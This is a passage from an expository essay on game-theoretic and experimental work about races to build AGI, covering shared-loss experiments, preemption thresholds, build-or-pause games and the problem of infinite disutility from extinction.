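Gan explains this by asking how much one more month of delay must cut cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, for a lab to accept it. Under the common rule, the cut must be at least 0.25 percent, to make up for getting the profits later. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 come from the contest, since a lab that waits while its rivals don't is more likely to lose the prize.

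Gan's sensitivity checks also show that the severity ratio, L/V, matters a good deal even when it is small. If the prize is worth only as much as a lab's ordinary business, the ratio rises from 1/3 to 1 and the risk from racing falls from 75 to 49 percent. If the prize is worth nine times as much, the ratio falls to 1/9, the labs devote all the computing power they can to research, and the risk rises to 81 percent.

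Gan's equations imply that making the ordinary business ever more valuable would lower the risk only to about 12 percent, the figure for labs with no prize to fight over. The labs would have more to lose, but they would also be more impatient to finish the race and enjoy the profits. A loss unrelated to future profits, such as the deaths of the people running the labs, would push the risk lower.

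These results depend on a 75 percent risk at full speed, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the top of a range. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, racing labs take that full risk and a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the gap is smaller but still wide.

One lab with a much greater fear of catastrophe than its rivals would not close the gap. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. One fearful player was enough to bring the risk close to its lower value in the effort game because the only other player then had nobody to race against, whereas Gan's other two labs still race each other.

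### How people respond to shared losses

All these models assume that people weigh a loss in proportion to its size. Experiments with shared losses partly test this assumption, but only with modest amounts of money at stake.

The best-known design is a climate game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds they put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses that money with a probability that the players know in advance. Half the groups reached the target when that probability was 90 percent, but hardly any did when it was 50 or 10 percent.

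People in the game respond to the probability of a shared loss, and in theory they should. Reaching the target takes half of everyone's money, so a group does better by reaching it only if the probability of loss is above 50 percent. But contributing nothing is also an equilibrium at any probability short of certainty, and even at 90 percent half the groups failed to reach the target. The game does not test the effect of a larger loss, because players can lose only the money they have kept.

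AI agents seem to respond less to the risk of loss than people do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,950 games of this kind played by five language models. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every probability of loss above zero. Four of the five contributed even when the probability was zero and a contribution could only cost them money. Several models correctly identified the more profitable strategy at a given risk but still contributed about the same amount. Agents like these would look very cautious in a dangerous race, but they wouldn't adjust their caution to the level of danger.

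*Adversity is a school of wisdom* (Köke, Lange and Nicklisch, 2015) compares the size and likelihood of a loss more directly. In its experiment, 280 students played in groups of four. In every round there was a 50 percent chance that each member of the group would lose 20 of their 25 tokens, and each player could pay 5 tokens to help protect the group. Each payment cut the size of the loss by 4 tokens in one version and its probability by 10 percentage points in another. In both versions, a payment lowered every member's expected loss by 2 tokens, so it benefited the group but left the payer worse off.

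Players paid 59 percent of the time when paying made a random loss less likely, 38 percent when it made a random loss smaller, and 26 percent when it made a certain loss smaller. Standard theory predicts no difference between these versions for risk-neutral players. For mildly risk-averse players, it predicts the opposite order for the two random losses, with more cooperation on reducing the loss's size than on reducing its probability.

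Köke and colleagues suggest that regret is part of the reason, because a player who refuses to help prevent an all-or-nothing loss may turn out to have caused it. This is encouraging for a race to AGI, where players can make extinction less likely but not less severe. But part of the effect came from experience. Players who had refused to pay started paying 22 percent of the time after a loss, against 13 percent when the group had escaped one. No one would be left to learn from extinction, so regret could help only if people anticipated it.

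Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, varied what players knew about the size of the loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy 10 chips at €0.10 and 10 more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Every member lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. Players could make non-binding announcements of their intentions beforehand.

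| What players knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of €15, threshold of 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Loss between €10 and €20, threshold of 150 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Loss of €15, threshold between 100 and 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but uncertainty about the threshold had disastrous results. The average loss was €15 throughout, so the experiment shows that people can cope with a loss of unknown size, but it does not show how they would respond to a much larger one.

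A large enough loss could lead even a purely selfish player to help prevent catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is uncertain and a group has bought its 100 cheap chips. Each further chip costs €1 and cuts the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. With a loss of €15, that reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays. So the chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the person who buys it. It would be worth more than €1 to the buyer only if the loss were above €95. No student could have lost that much, since each started with only €31.

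*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports the same pattern in later experiments. Groups coordinated well when they knew the threshold and usually failed when they didn't, although an uncertain threshold still led to more cooperation than no threshold. AGI developers face the harder case, because nobody can tell them in advance how much haste is too much. For them to cooperate, the severity ratio would have to be high enough that even a small reduction in risk is worthwhile for the developer who makes it.

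A recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), comes closer to a technology race. It matched 338 people in pairs to race by taking safe or unsafe steps. As in *Humans Are More Diverse*, failure hurt only the player who took the risks. A player who took only unsafe steps and won had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the version, and one who mixed safe and unsafe steps faced a proportionally smaller risk.

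Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often people chose unsafe steps, and neither did their general attitude to risk. They responded more to their rivals. Players were more likely to take an unsafe step just after their opponent had taken one, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those in front. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses behind these last findings in advance, and the findings can't separate cause from correlation with certainty. But they fit the pattern in Roussel and colleagues' model, where a loss nine times the size of the prize is enough to stop a race between equals, and a much smaller loss is enough if neither side has started racing.

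## When the size of the loss does not slow the race

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that joins a race already under way adds 2.7 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so it will stay out if the loss from a catastrophe is large enough. If joining added nothing to that chance, no loss would be large enough to keep the state out. Tan argues that joining the race to AGI adds nothing, and that states will therefore race just as hard however bad the catastrophe would be.

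### Leading and following

Tan models two states that could each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and pays a one-off cost, I. The other is the follower. With probability q the AGI is unsafe, and then each state loses L. (More time for safety research before deployment makes q smaller.) If the AGI is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value, V, and the leader gets the rest. The two positions are worth:

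- leading: (1 − q) × (1 − S) × V − q × L − I
- following: (1 − q) × S × V − q × L

The expected loss, q × L, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. As long as S is below one half, leading is the better position whenever V is above

I / ((1 − q) × (1 − 2S))

which Tan calls the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain L.

A state could also ask whether deploying is worth more than nothing at all. For that, V has to be above

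(I + q × L) / ((1 − q) × (1 − S))

This is the survival threshold, and it rises with L.

Suppose the follower gets no share, the cost is 10 and the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The last column gives the threshold for a planner who adds both states' payoffs and so counts the loss twice.

| Loss L | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Planner's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
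| 1,000 | 11.1 | 122 | 233 |
| 10,000 | 11.1 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

When V lies between the first two thresholds, a state deploys even though it expects to end up worse off than if AGI had never existed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". At V = 20 and L = 100, leading is worth −2 and following is worth −10. At L = 10,000, leading is worth −992 and following is worth −1,000. Leading is better by 8 in both cases, even though the loss is a hundred times larger in the second.

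The suicide region gets wider as L grows, but in this version of the model, a worse catastrophe doesn't make states race harder. They deploy at the same V as before, and only the outcome gets worse.

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that showed everyone how bad a larger one could be, would not slow the race by itself. That follows if the disaster changes only people's beliefs about L. If it also changed their estimate of q, it would have some effect, because the preemption threshold depends on q. A rise in q from 10 to 50 percent would raise the threshold from 11.1 to 20.

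A cost that only the leader pays doesn't cancel either. Tan proposes that a state deposit money before deploying AGI and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In the model, a liability of 2L, twice the loss from global ruin, would raise the preemption threshold to the planner's. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, since neither state would have any reason to lead if the follower got half.

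A comparison with nuclear deterrence shows why the loss cancels out in the AGI race. A state that strikes first might destroy the enemy's arsenal and win V, or fail and lose L to retaliation. If it waits, the peace holds and it loses nothing. With the same numbers as before (a cost of 10 and a 90 percent chance of success), the prize needed to justify a first strike rises from 22 when L = 100 to 1,122 when L = 10,000. Striking first has the same payoff here as leading does in the AGI race. Only the payoff from waiting differs, because a state that waits in the AGI race still faces the risks of a rival's AGI.

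The result depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy AGI, the other will. In this model, a follower is a state whose rival has already deployed, so comparing leading with following leaves out the case where neither deploys.

### A rival who might not build

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, puts that possibility back in. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. People often describe the AI race this way. The post replaces the description with a small game:

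1. Each of two sides either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0.
2. If only one side builds, it wins the race. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.
3. The winner loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides then lose L.
4. Otherwise the winner gains V and the loser loses V, because the winner takes what it gains from the loser.

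One side's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q)V − qL |
| Build | (1 − q)V − qL | −qL |

When the rival pauses, building is better than pausing only if q is below V/(V + L). This is the same cut-off as for a planner with no rivals, since a side that builds alone gets the whole prize and creates the whole risk. When the rival also builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − q)V, and L cancels, as it does in Tan's model.

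A huge L therefore makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual racing remains one too. Both sides can settle on pausing once L is above 9V if q is 10 percent, or above 99V if q is 1 percent. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. In this game, the threshold is 50 percent only if the loss from extinction equals the gain from winning.

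What should a side do if it isn't sure about its rival? Say it thinks the rival will pause with probability r. If it builds, the chance of catastrophe is q. If it pauses, the chance is (1 − r) × q, because the rival may build anyway. Its own contribution to the risk is the difference, r × q, and building is better only if

r × q × L < (1 − q) × V

With q at 10 percent and L at 100V, a side should build only if it puts the chance that its rival will pause below 9 percent. At L = 1,000V the figure is 0.9 percent. L drops out completely only for a side that is certain its rival will build, and the graver the loss, the closer to certain it has to be. (The rival has to hold off for good, or at least until someone has made the technology safe. A rival that only starts later will bring the same risk later.)

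Such certainty can be mistaken. The American physicists who worried in 1942 about igniting the atmosphere believed they were racing a German bomb. Polborn quotes a memoir by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which says that similar worries contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue one. Germany had surrendered before the first American test in July 1945, so the Americans were not running a risk that Germany would otherwise have run. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, had said it should stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million. For someone building alone, that limit implies a severity ratio of about 333,000.

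A report from the research organisation RAND reaches the same two-sided result by another route. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI, and that each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a baseline rival then raises a country's expected winnings by

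(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, that gain is 20. If c is below 20, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do. If c is above 20, both keeping to the baseline is also an equilibrium. But a country whose rival is accelerating bears c whether or not it accelerates too, so it will accelerate however large c is.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that may last many rounds, with some profit from lesser AI in each. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round and each country sticks to one pace throughout. With a shared loss of 100, restraint is stable as long as accelerating alone adds no more than about 9 in profit per round. With a loss of 1,000, that limit rises to 109.

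Tan replies that this describes countries deciding whether to start a race, but that the race has already begun and each side should expect the other to accelerate. The two models use the same algebra but different assumptions about what a country can still expect its rival to do.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that restraint remains possible even under the assumptions that lead people to favour a race. These are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. A technology that could overpower every army would also be a mortal danger to a state that lost control of it. States would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they thought others were racing, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project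 apart from ordinary commercial AI, so states could verify an agreement.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If so, a state that takes its rival's racing as given overlooks an effect of its own choice.

In some models, restraint has little chance until extinction is added. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a one-off game between the United States and China in which the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

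### When a second builder adds to the risk

In the build-or-pause game, only the winner's AI matters, so a second builder leaves q unchanged. Abraham and colleagues likewise assume that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full shared loss, and they note that the game would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one did. It seems plausible that a second would add risk, since two rivals may hurry more than one builder would, and the loser's AI might also escape control.

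Let the risk be q1 with one builder and q2 with two. A side whose rival is building then gets −(1 − q1)V − q1 × L if it pauses, and −q2 × L if it builds. Pausing is better if

L > (1 − q1) × V / (q2 − q1)

The denominator is the side's own contribution to the risk. With V = 1, and a risk of 10 percent if the rival builds alone, the formula gives these results:

| Risk if both build | Own contribution | Loss above which pausing is best |
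|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | no loss is large enough |
| 10.1% | 0.1 points | 900 |
| 11% | 1 point | 90 |
| 15% | 5 points | 18 |
| 19% | 9 points | 10 |

Above these values of L, a side should pause whatever its rival does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. If L has no upper limit, any contribution above zero makes pausing best for large enough L.

The loss L affects a player's choice only if that choice changes the risk q. In the effort contest, every unit of effort added to the risk, so a larger loss always slowed the race. In Tan's model, choosing to lead or follow doesn't change q, so the size of L doesn't affect that choice.

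How much a second lab adds to the total risk depends on why AGI is dangerous. If the danger comes from each lab's own mistakes, the risks are close to independent, and when each lab has a 10 percent risk, the second raises the total from 10 to about 19 percent. If the danger comes from the technology itself and is the same for everyone, a second lab may add almost nothing. The fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere was of this second kind, because if that were possible, the first large explosion would have done it, whoever set it off.

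A player's effect on q can also depend on whether they become more or less reckless. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player's choice alone sets q, so there is a wide range of equilibria. Everyone choosing maximum recklessness is always one of them, however large L is, because no player can make the world safer by being less reckless alone.

The risk in the safest equilibrium does fall as L grows. Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to recklessness. For two players, under a contest rule that cubes each player's strength before taking shares, the resulting formula gives a risk of 6.7 percent when L is 10V, 0.74 percent when it is 100V and 0.075 percent when it is 1,000V. If players moved one after another, this equilibrium would be the only one. But a more decisive contest can cancel the reduction in risk from a larger loss. If the rule raised strength to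 the power of 30 instead of 3, players with L = 100V would face a risk of about 7 percent, roughly the same as players with L = 10V under the cubed rule.

All players in Polborn's model also end up equally reckless, even if some fear extinction far more than others. A fearful player who lagged behind would give up part of their chance of winning without reducing q, so the boldest player's preferences determine how safe an equilibrium can be.

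### Firms that race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies. Each firm in their model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely if it wins. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value.

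Suppose AGI carries a 10 percent risk of a loss of 20, whoever builds it, and the firm that builds it first gets a prize of 1 if the loss does not occur. Building it first is then worth 0.9 − 2, or −1.1. If a rival builds it first, the firm gets no prize and expects to lose 2. If the loss is 200 instead, these payoffs become −19.1 and −20. Winning is still worth 0.9 more than letting a rival win, although the firm would much prefer that nobody built AGI.

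The larger loss does make a rule that binds all firms more valuable to each of them. If a rule cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, it would reduce each firm's expected loss by 1.8 when L is 20 and by 18 when L is 200. As its fear of extinction rises, a firm can therefore want regulation more and still not slow down. In the account by UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita makes the related point that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

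A firm acting alone can reduce the risk more if its rivals believe it will hold back. UChicago Harris reports that when one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. The firm's contribution to the risk then includes its effect on its rivals, so the size of the loss, L, again affects how fast it chooses to go.

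According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the critical level the market is on. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra money on safety to lower the risk.

### Stopping when the rival is watching

Fudenberg and Koh study what a firm can achieve by holding back when its rival can react. In their model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and neither can restart. The more advanced firm's technology determines the hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, which disappears once both have stopped.

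If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes beyond the point at which a firm would no longer want to pull ahead even if its rival's technology stayed frozen. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it stop and will have no reason to go on alone, so stopping removes all the remaining risk.

The risk of disaster can still be very high by the time firms reach the threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, when the firms are level, either can raise its profits at a rate of 80 percent per unit of time by pulling ahead. With one set of their illustrative values, the hazard starts at 20 percent per unit of time and grows at a rate of 40 percent, so it matches the rate of profit growth after about 3.5 units. By then the chance that disaster has already happened is 78 percent. A firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 units, at a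 cumulative risk of 44 percent.

The firms accept such risks because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. With the same numbers, both would stop at once if extinction also brought each firm a separate loss worth more than three times the profits it could earn forever with its initial technology. The larger loss deters the firms here because each can end the danger by stopping first.

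Rivals may take time to notice that a firm has stopped, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that if they notice slowly enough, there are equilibria in which both firms race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose too much ground before its rival followed. Even a slow response greatly reduces the risk. With a constant hazard of 10 percent a year, and a rival that takes a year on average to notice and then stops, the chance of disaster after a firm stops is 9 percent. If the rival takes ten years on average, the chance is 50 percent, whereas disaster is certain if neither firm ever stops. A large enough loss from disaster, separate from the lost profits, would make stopping worthwhile even when the profits at stake would not.

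Lack of trust can also keep firms racing. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would both stop immediately if they trusted each other, but each suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster, and faster detection can at first make disaster more likely because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. If a rival never stops, a firm can't prevent disaster by stopping, so L cancels again. Adding a separate loss to the model would reduce the level of trust that firms need, but never to zero.

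### Rivals who each think themselves safer

So far a player's contribution to the risk has been positive or zero. It becomes negative if the player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. The player then expects to lower q by building AGI first, so a larger L gives it more reason to hurry.

Tan works this out for a race in which the follower gets no share. Let the gap be the rival's risk minus the player's own, as the player sees them. Leading is then better than following by

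(1 − q) × V − I + L × gap

where q is the player's own risk. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". The preemption threshold falls to

(I − L × gap) / (1 − q)

Take a state that puts its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 11 percent, with the cost still at 10.

| Loss L | Threshold with no gap | Threshold with a one-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
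| 1,000 | 11.1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 11.1 | −100 |

At L = 1,000, the state is willing to deploy AGI even if safe AGI would bring it no benefit. At L = 10,000, it would deploy even if safe AGI left it almost 100 worse off, just to keep its rival from deploying first. A player who put avoiding extinction ahead of everything else would act on a perceived gap of any size. Tan points out that a warning shot could also speed up this race by making each side more afraid of what the other might release.

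Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. Each may sincerely believe that his own company is the safer one, but if both believe this, at least one is wrong.

A state can easily lose even a real safety advantage by deploying early. Tan assumes that the risk shrinks at a constant rate as safety research continues. If ten years of research would reduce the risk to 10 percent, deploying five months early would leave it at 11 percent, erasing the state's one-point advantage.

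The saviour premium also rests on the assumption that the rival will deploy. In the build-or-pause game, if one side's AI has a 10 percent risk of causing extinction and the rival pauses, building adds 10 percentage points of risk, however dangerous the rival's AI would have been. If the rival's AI has an 11 percent risk and the two sides are equally likely to win, building lowers the overall risk only if the rival is more than 95 percent likely to build. If racing raises the risk of both AIs by more than half a percentage point, building makes extinction more likely even when the rival is certain to build.

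## Infinite disutility

All the losses so far have been finite, even when they were thousands of times the prize. In *The fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, Schell (1982) called the stake in extinction "humanly speaking, infinite" because extinction would end every human purpose at once. Nobody knew whether a nuclear war would kill everyone, but Schell argued that even a chance of extinction carried an infinite stake, since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". Schell concluded that people have no right to gamble with extinction, and that its possibility and its certainty are morally the same.

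Schell offered the multiplication only as an analogy. Taken literally, it rules out saying that a small risk of extinction is better than a large one.

### Every risk gets the same score

As with the planner's two risky projects, a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and a 99 percent risk both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer the safer option. For the same reason, a treaty that cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.1 percent wouldn't raise expected utility, which is a problem for an argument against nuclear weapons.

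Philosophers know this problem from Pascal's wager. In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal argued that everyone should resolve to believe in God, because even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants Pascal's premises and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and resolves to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as resolving to believe outright, and so does a plan to believe only if a lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has the same expected utility, because there is some chance that the drinker will end up believing anyway.

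Hájek builds on earlier work by the philosophers Antony Duff and Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey pointed out that an act with a 99 percent chance of heaven ties with one that has a 1 percent chance, although anyone who wants to go to heaven should strongly prefer the first.

If extinction has infinite disutility, any chance of it makes an option as bad as the worst one. A planner who chooses a perfectly safe project, but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of approving the wrong project by mistake, has an expected utility of minus infinity. Many philosophers hold that a rational person assigns zero probability only to contradictions. Human extinction next year is not a contradiction, whatever anyone does today, so on this view every option has an expected utility of minus infinity. The planner then has no reason to prefer the safe project to near-certain extinction, or even a pay rise to a pay cut. Hájek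 concludes that either decision theory or this naive kind of infinite utility must be abandoned.

### The effort contest with an infinite loss

In the effort contest, where all effort adds to the risk, an infinite L makes the equilibria depend on how many players race:

- **Nobody races.** There is no risk, and each of the n players expects V/n if all have an equal chance of the prize. A player who made any effort would expect minus infinity, so this is an equilibrium.
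- **One player races.** That player could remove the whole risk by stopping, so this is not an equilibrium.
- **Two or more players race.** Everyone expects minus infinity, and would still expect it if any one player stopped. Nobody can gain by changing their own effort, so this is an equilibrium however hard the players race.

Two racing labs are therefore in equilibrium whether their combined risk of extinction is 99 percent or one in a billion. The one remaining exception is a lone racer, who can bring the risk to zero by stopping. But if an asteroid might wipe out humanity whatever the labs do, stopping no longer brings the risk to zero. Every combination of efforts is then an equilibrium, so the model can't be used to predict what the labs will do.

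When L is very large but finite, players still gain by slowing down. Suppose two players each add 20 percentage points of risk, so q is 40 percent. If one of them halves its effort, q falls to 30 percent, and that player gains about 100V if L is 1,000V, or about 100,000V if L is 1,000,000V. Because this gain grows in proportion to L, the equilibrium risk shrinks towards zero as L rises. When L is infinite, the player's expected payoff is minus infinity whether or not it slows down, so it gains nothing by doing so.

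Universal restraint is an equilibrium only when L is infinite. With a finite L, a player whose rivals make no effort can win the whole prize with an effort so small that the risk hardly matters, but no effort is small enough for that when L is infinite. The payoffs also jump at infinity. As a finite L grows, the value of a two-player race to each player shrinks towards zero, whereas two players who both hold back at L = infinity can expect V/2 each.

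If there is no background risk, one could argue that sensible players would still hold back, because doing so is infinitely better if everyone else holds back and no worse if they don't. Game theorists say that such a choice "weakly dominates" the alternatives. The argument fails when there is background risk, because holding back is then never better.

If L is infinite, a player who calculates expected utility has a reason to pause only if it is certain the others will pause, even without background risk. In the build-or-pause game, a side with a large finite L should pause even if it thinks its rival will probably build. With an infinite L, a side that is 99.9 percent sure its rival will pause has an expected utility of minus infinity whether it pauses or builds.

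Turrini (2018) notes in *Endogenous games with goals* that games with infinite utilities may have no Nash equilibrium and that standard expected utility doesn't apply to them.

### Infinite expected losses from finite disasters

An expected loss can be infinite even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. Suppose a disaster might cause a loss of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on without end, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Each possible disaster adds 1 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many, so the expected loss is infinite. If the probabilities were instead 1 in 20, 1 in 400, 1 in 8,000 and so on, the disasters would add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of 1. The expected loss is finite if the probabilities fall fast enough to offset the growing losses.

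Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for climate change they may not. This "dismal theorem" relies on two assumptions:

- **Fat tails.** The probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman derives this from ignorance. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, people have to estimate its width from limited data, and averaging over all the widths it might have produces a curve with fatter tails.
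- **Unlimited need.** An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Together, these imply that people today should give up an unlimited amount of consumption for one guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman didn't mean this literally, and set a floor on consumption to keep the result finite. The floor depends on λ, which measures how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction. For one person's risk of death, λ is roughly 100 times yearly consumption, and for the end of civilisation it is presumably much higher. According to the theorem, the value of that guaranteed unit grows without limit as λ does, however much data people collect.

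With a standard level of risk aversion, Weitzman's utility function implies that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability p of a life-ending catastrophe is

pλ / (1 + pλ)

If p is 0.5 percent, that share is 33 percent when λ is 100, 83 percent when λ is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example) and 98 percent when λ is 10,000. The infinity is gone, but the answer now depends heavily on λ, whose value nobody knows.

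The economist William Nordhaus thought both assumptions were too strong. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) argues that if utility fell to minus infinity as consumption approached zero, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid, however unlikely it was to hit the Earth. Fat tails alone also don't guarantee an infinite expected loss. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption level c is proportional to c raised to the power k, so a lower k means a fatter tail. If α measures risk aversion, the expected loss of utility is finite as long as α is below k + 2. When k is 1, for example, the expected loss is finite for an α of 2.5 and infinite for an α of 3.5.

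Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail was too thin for the theorem to apply, unless people were more averse to risk than they normally seem to be. But a record of disasters that countries survived may be a poor guide to extinction. *Testing the dismal theorem* looked for fat tails in estimates from three models of the economics of climate change. Two of the models did not support the theorem, but the third did at low discount rates.

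Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tails may be fat but rejects unlimited need. Having almost nothing to consume usually means death, and the value of avoiding death is very large but not infinite. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of future warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1 if there is no warming and rises with temperature until it reaches a cap. Pindyck's formulas give these expected values for the extra unit:

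| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63 |
| No cap | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any cap makes the value finite, and when the cap is low, the value is higher with a thin tail than with a fat one. With a fat tail, though, the value keeps growing as the cap rises. Weitzman anticipated such remedies and objected that they replace infinity with a large number that depends on an arbitrary choice of cap.

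An infinite expected loss also needn't determine policy. Nordhaus gives the example of asteroids too large to stop. They add the same loss to every policy, so a government can ignore them when choosing between policies, just as the states in Tan's model can ignore a loss they suffer whether they lead or follow. The government has to cancel the shared loss before adding up each policy's total, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

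Nobody seems to have worked out how the dismal theorem would apply to AI. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among other catastrophes to which it might apply, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement", but neither goes further. Applying it to extinction would require a fat tail in the loss L, because the probability q can't exceed 1. If L counts only people now alive, it has an upper limit, so the expected loss is finite. If L also counts future generations, and a future ten times as large is always at least a tenth as likely, the expected loss is infinite. But if AGI would improve the future by some fixed percentage, the expected prize is infinite too, and a player can't weigh one against the other.

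### Telling infinite losses apart

The simplest way to rank risks of an infinite loss is to add a rule for breaking ties. For Pascal's wager, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed choosing the option with the best chance of the infinite prize. The equivalent rule for extinction is to choose the option with the lowest probability of it, so a one-in-a-billion risk is preferable to a 99 percent risk. Under this rule, every player's best choice in the effort contest is to make no effort, whatever the others do, so universal restraint is the only equilibrium even with background risk.

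However, the tie-breaker can't rank two options that carry the same risk. Both still score minus infinity, so a lab facing the same risk either way would have no reason to prefer winning the prize to losing it. Adding a second rule for such cases leads to lexical priority.

Another approach is available if the loss is called infinite because humanity's future might last forever. For an endless afterlife, Hájek considers using average utility over time instead of the total. If each year of human survival is worth 1, the average is 1 when humanity survives forever and 0 when it ever dies out. The expected average is then the probability of surviving forever, which is higher for safer options. But a constant extinction risk of even one in a billion a year makes that probability zero, so every option scores zero and they are tied again.

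Mathematicians also have infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Hájek uses the surreal numbers, which John Conway invented. They include ω (omega), which is larger than every ordinary number, as well as ω/2, ω + 1 and ω². Hyperreal numbers, which are constructed differently, would also work. If extinction has a disutility of ω, a one-in-a-billion risk of it has an expected disutility of a billionth of ω, far less than the 0.99ω of a 99 percent risk. Expected utility can then rank the two risks without a tie-breaker, and the prize still affects the ranking when the risks are equal.

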